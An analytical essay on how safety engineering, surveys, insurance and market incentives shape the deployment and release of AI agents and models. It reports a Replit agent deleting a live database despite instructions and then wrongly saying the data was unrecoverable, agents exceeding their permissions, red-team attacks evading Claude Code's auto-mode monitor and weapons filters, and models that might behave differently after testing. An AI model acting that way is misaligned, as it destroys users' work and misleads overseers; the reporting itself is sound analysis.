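Companies mostly give AI agents jobs whose results they can check easily. When an automatic check or a restricted environment replaces constant human approval, users let agents work alone for longer. But many companies run agents with weak access controls, so poor safety doesn't seem to stop companies from starting to use them.

### What an agent is given

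Most of the agents that companies use in their own offices don't need a regulator's approval, so each company sets its own limits. An agent that handles refunds for an online shop needs data, such as customers' orders and messages, and tools, such as a connection to the payment system. It also needs the right to act, which might cover refunds of up to $50 and leave larger ones to a manager. Choi calls this combination "authority exposure", and an attacker who takes over the agent gets all of it.

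If an employee has to approve everything, the agent saves little work. Suppose a refund takes 6 minutes to handle by hand, and checking the agent's version takes 4. Checking every refund saves a third of the work. Checking one in ten saves 93 per cent, but the company then bears the cost of mistakes in the refunds nobody checks. If employees cost $30 an hour, a wrong refund costs $50 and checks catch every error, then checking one in ten is cheaper than checking them all as long as the agent gets fewer than 4 per cent of refunds wrong. If each mistake costs $5,000, as it might when an agent changes a supplier's contract, the limit is 0.04 per cent.

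Safety engineering can therefore win an agent more freedom by making mistakes rarer, making them less costly, or making them cheaper to find.

### How many companies use agents?

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, but it asks about AI of any kind, including chatbots that draft emails. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the figure at 24.6 per cent by early October. Large firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates that use among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7 per cent over the six latest surveys.

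Before November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so the older, lower figures aren't comparable. The newest figures may not be comparable either, because since October 19 the form has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", a change prompted by an executive order.

Other surveys have produced very different figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI. Part of the gap comes from how surveys count small firms. In last winter's Census data, 18 per cent of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that the figure rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Only about one business in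 ten answered the Census survey. Even among the firms that used AI, 57 per cent had it in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT.

The best recent figures on agents come from McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent had moved beyond pilots and were scaling up agents in some part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 per cent. Large companies may be pulling ahead because they can spread the cost of safeguards over more work, as a carmaker can spread the cost of one safety assessment over 100 identical robots. But they also have more engineers and more repetitive work to automate, which could explain the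 gap too.

Companies that use AI agents often don't let them work alone for long. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied 86 agents that were in use or on trial between April and November 2025, and interviewed 20 teams. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in. Nearly all the agents served people rather than other software, and just over half mainly served the company's own employees. Several teams chose to start with employees because mistakes did less damage inside the company and someone was there to notice them.

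Pan and colleagues recruited many of their respondents through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and agents have improved a lot since then. A later survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation for the computer-security industry, also found that few companies give agents full autonomy. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey* reports that 13 per cent ran fully autonomous agents, while 53 per cent let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review the riskier ones.

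### What companies say holds them back

The Census Bureau asks businesses that don't plan to use AI why not. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* analyses the answers from that state, whose businesses closely resemble the national average. Most said that AI wasn't applicable to them, and far more mentioned privacy or security than cost. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that businesses there most often cited a lack of need and a lack of skills, but those with ethical concerns considered these concerns the most serious barrier.

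These businesses were talking about AI in general, and most had probably never tried an agent. People who already run agents mention other problems. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of such people, which Baron (2026) describes in full in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. The Alliance asked them what would most help them expand their use of agents safely.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Who ran or paid for it |
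|---|---|---|---|
| NC Department of Commerce | North Carolina businesses not planning to use AI | Not applicable, 63%; lack of knowledge, 22%; privacy or security, 22%; cost, 7% | Government |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in organisations of all sizes | Running costs had limited their use of AI, about 20% | McKinsey, which advises on AI |
| Pan and colleagues | People who build agents | Reliability is the biggest challenge | Universities, IBM Research and a bank |
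| Baron | 228 IT and security staff | Seeing agents' actions in real time would help, 52%; telling agents and people apart would help, 45% | Aembit, which sells access control for agents |

People tend to name the problem they deal with at work. Engineers talk about reliability, and security staff talk about access. Aembit helped write a questionnaire about the problem its product is meant to solve.

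The obstacles companies report are weak evidence of what holds them back. A manager who answers "not applicable" may have looked into agents and found no use for them, or may never have thought about it. Companies' stated reasons for adopting AI aren't much better as evidence. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. People can also worry about a danger and go ahead anyway. In Baron's survey, 81 per cent agreed that someone could trick an agent into revealing passwords or similar secrets, but only 15 per cent said their organisation had no agents in production.

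### Two figures about access

Choi argues that companies' controls haven't kept up with their AI, and cites two figures as support. One is that 97 per cent of organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls. It comes from IBM (2025), whose annual report covered 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13 per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of that group, or about 76 organisations, had no access controls for AI. The figure isn't specifically about agents. It also can't show that controls prevent breaches unless we know how many of the other organisations lacked them too.

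In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five of 602 breached organisations had an AI-related breach, and 92 per cent of those lacked proper controls. Only 40 per cent of all organisations in the report had access controls on their AI models and data. If both numbers refer to the same kind of control, about 31 per cent of the organisations without controls had an AI breach, compared with 4 per cent of those with them. However, IBM sells security software, it may have asked the two questions differently, and people whose AI has just been attacked are more likely to decide that their controls weren't proper.

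The other is the figure of 74 per cent, mentioned earlier, for organisations that give agents more access than necessary. Baron's respondents were actually rating their agreement that agents "often receive more access than necessary". Only 21 per cent agreed strongly, and 53 per cent somewhat. Nobody inspected the agents' permissions. Choi's related figure, that 22 per cent of organisations apply access controls consistently, counts only those that answered "very consistently". Another 32 per cent answered "mostly consistently".

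Baron's more factual questions give better evidence of a problem. 18 per cent of respondents said that an agent's access usually depended on its own permissions, while 23 per cent said it depended on the requester's permissions and 11 per cent on a shared account. If an agent uses the requester's permissions, and a finance manager who can open the payroll asks it to book a flight, the agent can open the payroll too. Setting up separate permissions takes work, and about a quarter of respondents said that handling an agent's login details took at least four days of engineering.

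Companies have kept using agents despite all this. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the security company Zenity paid for. It found that 53 per cent of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47 per cent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Yet 73 per cent of Baron's respondents expected agents to become very important or critical to their organisation within 12 months. Sponsors who sell security have a reason to make the problem look large, but McKinsey's figures also show large companies quickly expanding their use of agents. As with Epic's sepsis tool, a product can spread widely before anyone has good evidence that it is safe.

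### What users approve

Records of what people do with agents are better evidence than surveys of what they think, but most public records come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic has published the most, covering its programming agent, Claude Code.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they were willing to say no when they had something substantial to read. The high approval rate therefore may not mean that nearly all the requests were harmless.

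To find out how closely people were reading, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, one ordinary request changed into a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. They caught about 17 per cent of them early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They might have paid more attention to their own company's code, but real users face many more requests over a working week.

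Having people answer each of an agent's requests slows them down and barely protects them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes 15 seconds to read and answer. A team that answers 10,000 requests spends about 42 hours on them. If it does no better than the testers, it catches between one and two of the ten dangerous commands, or about one for every 31 hours of work.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that constant permission requests had been pushing its engineers to do this. So without a better safeguard, many users would realistically have none.

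As described earlier, experienced users let Claude Code run without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. Their interruption rate rose from 5 to about 9 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's study. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. Growing trust probably isn't the only reason they approve fewer actions, since manual approval was the default and Anthropic acknowledges that some people may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

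Anthropic thinks users still give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Claude Code's longest stretches of work lasted about 45 minutes. But METR measured how long a task would take a human, and an agent may finish the same task much faster, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how big the overhang is. An even chance of success is also too low for most work that nobody will check.

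### Replacing the approval button

Engineers have two main substitutes for constant approval. One is the sandbox described earlier, which cut permission requests at Anthropic by 84 per cent. It has to restrict both internet connections and files, because otherwise an attacker who had taken control of the agent could send out any secrets it could read, or the agent could change system files and escape. A sandbox also takes a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

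The other substitute is a second AI model that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic calls this auto mode and began making it the default in August 2026. The model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the model, which missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to important live systems.

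Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more code changes for review. This is one of the few direct measurements of a safeguard increasing what agents do. But the figure comes from the seller, and customers chose whether to adopt auto mode, so those who did were probably keen users who would have produced more anyway. More changes may also not mean more useful work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. The two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work, so the experiment with the testers is better evidence that the automatic check catches more.

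The sandbox and the automatic check are evidence that safety engineering speeds deployment, because they let the agent do more while making it less dangerous. But manual approval is evidence that safety engineering slows deployment.

### After an agent breaks something

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an app with a programming agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised. The company separated customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on a test database couldn't destroy live data, and began building a mode that let the agent plan but not change anything.

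Amazon had a similar problem that December. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the company's programming agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system, causing a 13-hour disruption in one region of China to a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon disputed this account, saying that the cause was a person's misconfigured permissions and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. Afterwards it required a second person's review before anyone could access live systems.

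Both companies restricted their agents and carried on, which isn't surprising because they sell those agents and giving up on them would have hurt their business. A company that only buys agents could switch one off more easily. In Baron's survey, 49 per cent of organisations said they could disable a misbehaving agent's account, while 21 per cent relied only on manual intervention and 7 per cent had no clear way to cut off an agent's access.

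After the accidents involving Uber's and Cruise's self-driving cars, officials could order the cars off the road. They rarely have similar power over AI agents that do office work. The company using the agents decides whether to continue, and unless customers leave or sue, it may consider only its own losses.

### Why insurers are wary

Insurance could make companies take these risks more seriously, but some insurers currently prefer to avoid them. Verisk, which drafts policy wording that many insurers use, wrote optional standard clauses that exclude losses from generative AI. American insurers have been able to add them to general liability policies since January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI.

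One reason for caution is that many companies use the same few models. Imagine that an insurer covers 10,000 companies and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million a year because of an agent. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and its total bill will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million. If all the companies use one model and any fault would affect them all, there is a 99 per cent chance of no claims and a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion bill. The average bill is $100 million in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss. Robotaxi fleets pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

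A company whose insurance policy excludes AI can limit its agents to work where mistakes cost little, buy separate cover, or bear the risk itself. Big companies can bear it more easily, which may be another reason they are expanding faster, though nobody has shown that the exclusions have slowed anyone down. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers separate cover for agents that have passed an audit against its own safety standard. If such policies become common, finance departments will be able to put a price on safety work. For now, insurers have far less experience with agents than with Waymo's cars, and they were unsure what to charge for the cars even after 25 million miles of driving.

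### When checking gets cheap

Pan and colleagues found that in 2025, 74 per cent of the agents they studied depended mainly on human evaluation, and 75 per cent of teams used no formal benchmarks. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrading to a better model could break an agent that already worked. If people have to test everything again after each upgrade, that work also limits how quickly a company can benefit from progress in AI.

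Checking an agent's work is getting easier faster in software than in any other area. Programmers can test an agent's code automatically and undo a bad change, often before any customer sees it. Tinkoff and colleagues found that software engineering, IT and knowledge management are among the functions where companies most often scale up agents. Easier checking may partly explain why software engineering is in this group.

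Testing runs a program on only some inputs, while a machine-checked proof shows that the program has a certain property on every input the proof covers. A separate program checks each logical step, so the company doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. Such proofs have traditionally been far too expensive for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years, or about $4 million if each year of an expert's time costs $200,000.

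If AI made such proofs easy enough to produce routinely, a company could accept an agent's code without anyone reading every line, which would remove much of the delay from human review. But a proof covers only the property written down. A payment program proven never to crash may still send money to the wrong person, and it is harder to write down exactly what makes a refund fair or an email to an angry customer appropriate. Companies will probably have to keep checking such work by hand, or decide how many mistakes to accept.

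## Does the market reward AI developers for safety work?

AI developers can earn money by preventing harm that their customers notice and have to pay for. They gain much less by protecting other people, and least by preventing a rare catastrophe, which could cost the world far more than any company is worth. Competition gives companies that use AI a reason to make it safer, but it can also push developers to skip safety work to finish before their rivals.

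### One supplier, several customers

Companies often rent an AI model from a developer and adapt it to their own work, and both sides can make the result safer. A developer might train its model not to give legal advice. A travel agency that uses the model as a chatbot might train it further on questions about cancelled bookings.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University, models this arrangement in four steps. The supplier decides how much safety training to do. Each customer then bargains with the supplier over the fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes with the other customers for sales. Accidents cost the customers money, through fines and lost reputation, but cost the supplier nothing directly. More training makes accidents rarer, though each extra batch of data helps less than the one before.

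When AI developers' customers compete with each other, they tend to do more safety work than would maximise their industry's total profit. Suppose a travel agency spends $100,000 on making its chatbot safer. This saves it $60,000 in accidents, and its lower costs let it take $70,000 of profit from its rivals, so it comes out $30,000 ahead. If every agency does the same, none takes business from the others and each ends up $40,000 worse off, though travellers still get a safer chatbot.

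The effect is larger when the customers sell similar things. If there are five competitors and doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents, then by Tsoy's formulas, the training behind each product is 1.9 times the level that would maximise joint profit when the products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). It is 1.2 times that level when the products are quite different (0.2). But going from two close competitors to five cuts the training behind each product by 20 per cent, because each company sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents.

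The supplier may do too little safety training. Suppose $3 million of extra training would save each of five customers $1 million. The training is worth doing, but if the supplier can capture only half of the $5 million in savings through higher fees, it loses $500,000. The customers would gladly cover that loss between them, but each one negotiates separately, after the supplier has decided how much training to do. As long as the customers are adding training of their own, they make up for the missing training, so the supplier's neglect doesn't cause more accidents. It does waste money, because five companies each pay for work that the supplier could have done once.

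In this model, minimum standards can raise safety and never lower it. A strict standard also cuts profits, so customers may give up on the AI or the supplier may leave the market, which would slow adoption. A moderate standard for the supplier can raise profits, because it makes the supplier do work that its customers would otherwise duplicate. Subsidies for safety work raise both safety and profits, but someone has to pay for them.

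Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic language and bad advice, which developers can make steadily rarer by collecting more data, but it leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that regulators can enforce their standards perfectly, which is a strong assumption when the industry still lacks good ways to measure an agent's reliability.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum standard can reduce safety if it is low and applies only to the specialist companies that adapt a developer's AI. In their model, the developer and a specialist first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then makes the AI safer by some amount *x*, and the specialist adds a further amount *y*. Customers pay more for safer AI, so the revenue is *x* + *y*. The safety work costs the developer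 *x*² and the specialist *y*², so each further improvement costs a company more than the last.

If they split the revenue equally, the results are as follows.

| Minimum standard | Developer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
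| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that did nothing would sell a much less safe product. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can do nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist barely breaks even, and the AI is slightly less safe than before the rule. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist has this effect, and the worst cuts safety by a quarter.

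In Laufer and colleagues' model, standards for both companies double the safety of the product and raise both companies' profits. Without standards, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both stop too early. Each would do more if it could rely on the other to do more too, and the standards give them that assurance. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. In a second version of the model, where the companies also work on performance, standards for both can improve performance as well as safety.

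Tsoy attributes the disagreement over weak rules to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and competition. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. Tsoy's supplier negotiates its fee after doing the safety work, so it can charge customers for the effort it has saved them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer agrees to its share before doing any safety work, so it gains nothing by doing work that the law will force the specialist to do anyway. A regulator assessing whether a weak rule would backfire could therefore start by looking at how AI companies write their contracts.

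### Racing to finish first

In both of these models, safety work costs a company money but doesn't slow it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines the case where safety work also makes a team slower. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

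Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* on average. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

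es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and range of skill | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
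| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. It becomes less likely when skill matters more, because a team then gains little by skimping on safety. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, since only the weak teams take big risks and they seldom win. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If everyone knows every team's skill, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay in front.

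Governments have little influence over how much skill matters, but they may be able to reduce enmity by encouraging teams to merge or share their gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a clause that commits companies in advance to share extreme profits, which would make losing less costly.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like the teams in this model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's last move into account, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. So people don't take risks only because they like risk. However, the stakes in an experimental game are far lower than in a real race, because participants don't face a real disaster.

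The racing model's biggest gap is that it leaves out customers and regulators. The winner builds its AI and gets the prize without having to persuade anyone to buy or allow the AI.

### Would anyone buy unsafe AI?

Some people who expect very powerful AI soon think this gap reverses the conclusion. They argue that nobody would buy a cleaning robot that might kill the cat, and no government would knowingly let a company release a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Public alarm will grow as AI becomes more powerful, and the response could be as sudden and clumsy as the lockdowns of 2020. A developer that can prove its AI is safe could then sell it while its rivals wait for permission. If so, even a developer that cares only about winning the race should spend heavily on safety, because cutting it would lower its chance of winning.

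*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay from the company AE Studio, argues that the usual idea of an alignment tax may be wrong, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and the leading AI companies adopted it because it made their models much more useful. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that this kind of training improved large models but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) less capable. AE Studio does alignment research, so it has an interest in persuading companies that such research pays.

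Readers raised good objections to the essay. One said that the people comparing answers reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. If a developer told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be even more capable, and users do complain when models refuse requests. On this view, the part of the training that prevents harm still reduces capability, but the rest more than makes up for it. Another reader noted that alignment research can improve AI on average while safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI. The essay's reply was that some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability, and are worth looking for even if safety requires some sacrifice overall.

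Human feedback also rewards only what the people giving it can see, so training rewards answers that look right but contain mistakes they don't notice. Buyers have the same problem. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, cost the company about $20 billion directly, and it lost many orders. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid this, yet it sold the plane, and regulators approved it and airlines bought it because they didn't recognise the danger in time. AI may be harder to judge than an airliner, since a capable enough model could behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

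The argument that unsafe AI won't sell is strongest for AI that is obviously unsafe. A model that works well for a year and then does something terrible could sell very well until then.

### Three kinds of harm

How much a developer gains from safety work depends on who would otherwise have been hurt, and on whether they would have known.

When an agent sends refunds to the wrong people or deletes a database, the company that bought it bears the loss. Suppose 1,000 companies each lose $10,000 a year to an agent's mistakes, and its developer finds a way to halve those losses. The customers save $5 million a year, and if the developer can raise its fees by half of that, it should be willing to spend up to $2.5 million a year on the improvement. The market works best for this kind of harm, which is the kind in Tsoy's model, but customers still have to notice the mistakes. Hospitals bought Epic's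 sepsis tool for years before outside researchers measured how many cases it missed.

Developers gain much less from preventing harm to outsiders. Suppose criminals use an AI model to defraud strangers of $10 million a year. A filter that stopped them would cost the developer $2 million a year, plus $1 million in lost business because it would also block some honest users. Society would be $7 million better off, but the developer would be $3 million worse off, because the fraud victims aren't customers and can't pay it higher fees. If the developer had to pay for at least 30 per cent of the harm, the filter would pay for itself. Bad publicity might have a similar effect if people learned which company's model the criminals had used.

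A rare and vast harm is different because no company could pay for it. For example, a developer worth $1 trillion whose AI had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 trillion of damage would create an expected harm of $50 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss would be at most $1 billion a year, a fiftieth of the total. Even the strictest liability law wouldn't change this. Customers wouldn't learn much from experience either, because there is a 99 per cent chance that the harm wouldn't occur in ten years.

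Managers may also consider only the short term. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment tax as work that a company expects to help align very powerful AI but to hurt its finances over the next 3 to 12 months. Over such a short period, almost any work that only helps prevent a later catastrophe counts as a tax. The essay recommends looking for safety techniques that also pay off soon and making sure companies know about them.

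The people who run AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe too, so they have a reason for caution apart from profit, but competition can cancel it. Suppose the winner of a race gets $100 billion and the loser $10 billion, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs both companies everything they have, whichever launches first. Each company is $90 billion better off winning if there is no disaster, and nothing it does changes the chance of one, so it races however bad the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion with a fuller model. The result depends on the risk being the same whoever wins. A company that thought its rival was more careful, or would also wait, would have a reason to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competition can affect governments in the same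 way, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the contest to be first, and the rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it adds. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

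These figures aren't forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how strong the contest really is. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the contest accounts for less of the difference.

More safety research helps in Gan's model, but not enough to offset the risk from racing. Requiring every company to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the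 race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster.

Publishing research would slow development, at least in theory. If every company had to share its discoveries at once, none would have a lead to protect, and Gan finds that they would all slow to the jointly best pace. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous is compatible with this, because it concerns information about rivals' progress. A company that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

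The market might do more to prevent a catastrophe if smaller accidents of the same kind came first. Makers of CT scanners invented ways to reduce radiation after hospitals gave hundreds of patients overdoses, because all buyers then knew about a danger that few had considered before. An AI that tried to escape its developer's control and failed could have a similar effect on AI companies. If the first serious attempt succeeded, customers would learn about the danger too late to reward anyone for preventing it.

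## How has safety work changed the release of AI models?

Safety work has brought some AI models to the public sooner and held others back. Training on human feedback made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved, and filters let Anthropic sell the public a kind of model it had previously given only to selected organisations. But the US government forced that model off the market for 19 days because of a reported way around the filters. Developers have also weakened their promises to hold back dangerous models, arguing that their rivals wouldn't wait.

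### What InstructGPT measured

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word in internet text. The model wrote fluently but often failed to do what people asked, because continuing a web page is a different task from following instructions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions better. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly.

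When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. The computing needed to write each word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model would have needed less than a hundredth as much. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so its appeal wasn't limited to the people who helped train it.

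InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text provided, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on tests of bias.

The training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, which was predicting ordinary text. The contractors liked the resulting answers just as much.

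OpenAI used much the same method to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The method made chatbots sellable because people could ask for something in plain words and usually get it. This is good evidence that alignment work can speed deployment, though what customers gained was mostly a model that follows instructions. Such a model may also follow harmful instructions, so developers have had to add safeguards that make it refuse some of them.

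### Filters got cheaper

Anthropic runs filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version of the filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. It also led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

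Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic improved the filters. It paid testers to try to get past each version.

| Version | Computing cost, compared with the older filters | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One stronger filter that reads questions and answers together | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
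| A cheap filter first, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The final version's first check reuses calculations Claude has already made while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computing. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate model for closer checking. If the older filters added 23.7 per cent to computing, the new ones add about 0.8 per cent, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 per cent. A developer that spent $1 billion a year running its models would save about $230 million.

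The project's later versions were safer than the original and had far lower computing costs. Someone who looked only at the second version would have concluded that better safety costs more, because failures halved but computing costs rose by half.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a fall of about a third in wrongful refusals, from 0.073 per cent with the older filters to 0.05 per cent with the new ones. They compare the new rate with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, which makes the fall look larger. The 2025 figure may be higher partly because that paper counted conversations, each of which can contain many queries.

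### One model, two products

Those filters cover a narrow set of topics. In 2026 Anthropic needed much broader ones, because its newest models had become very good at hacking. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software. It said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

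In early June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. In the system card, which reports a model's safety tests, Anthropic (2026) calls them "two configurations" of one model.

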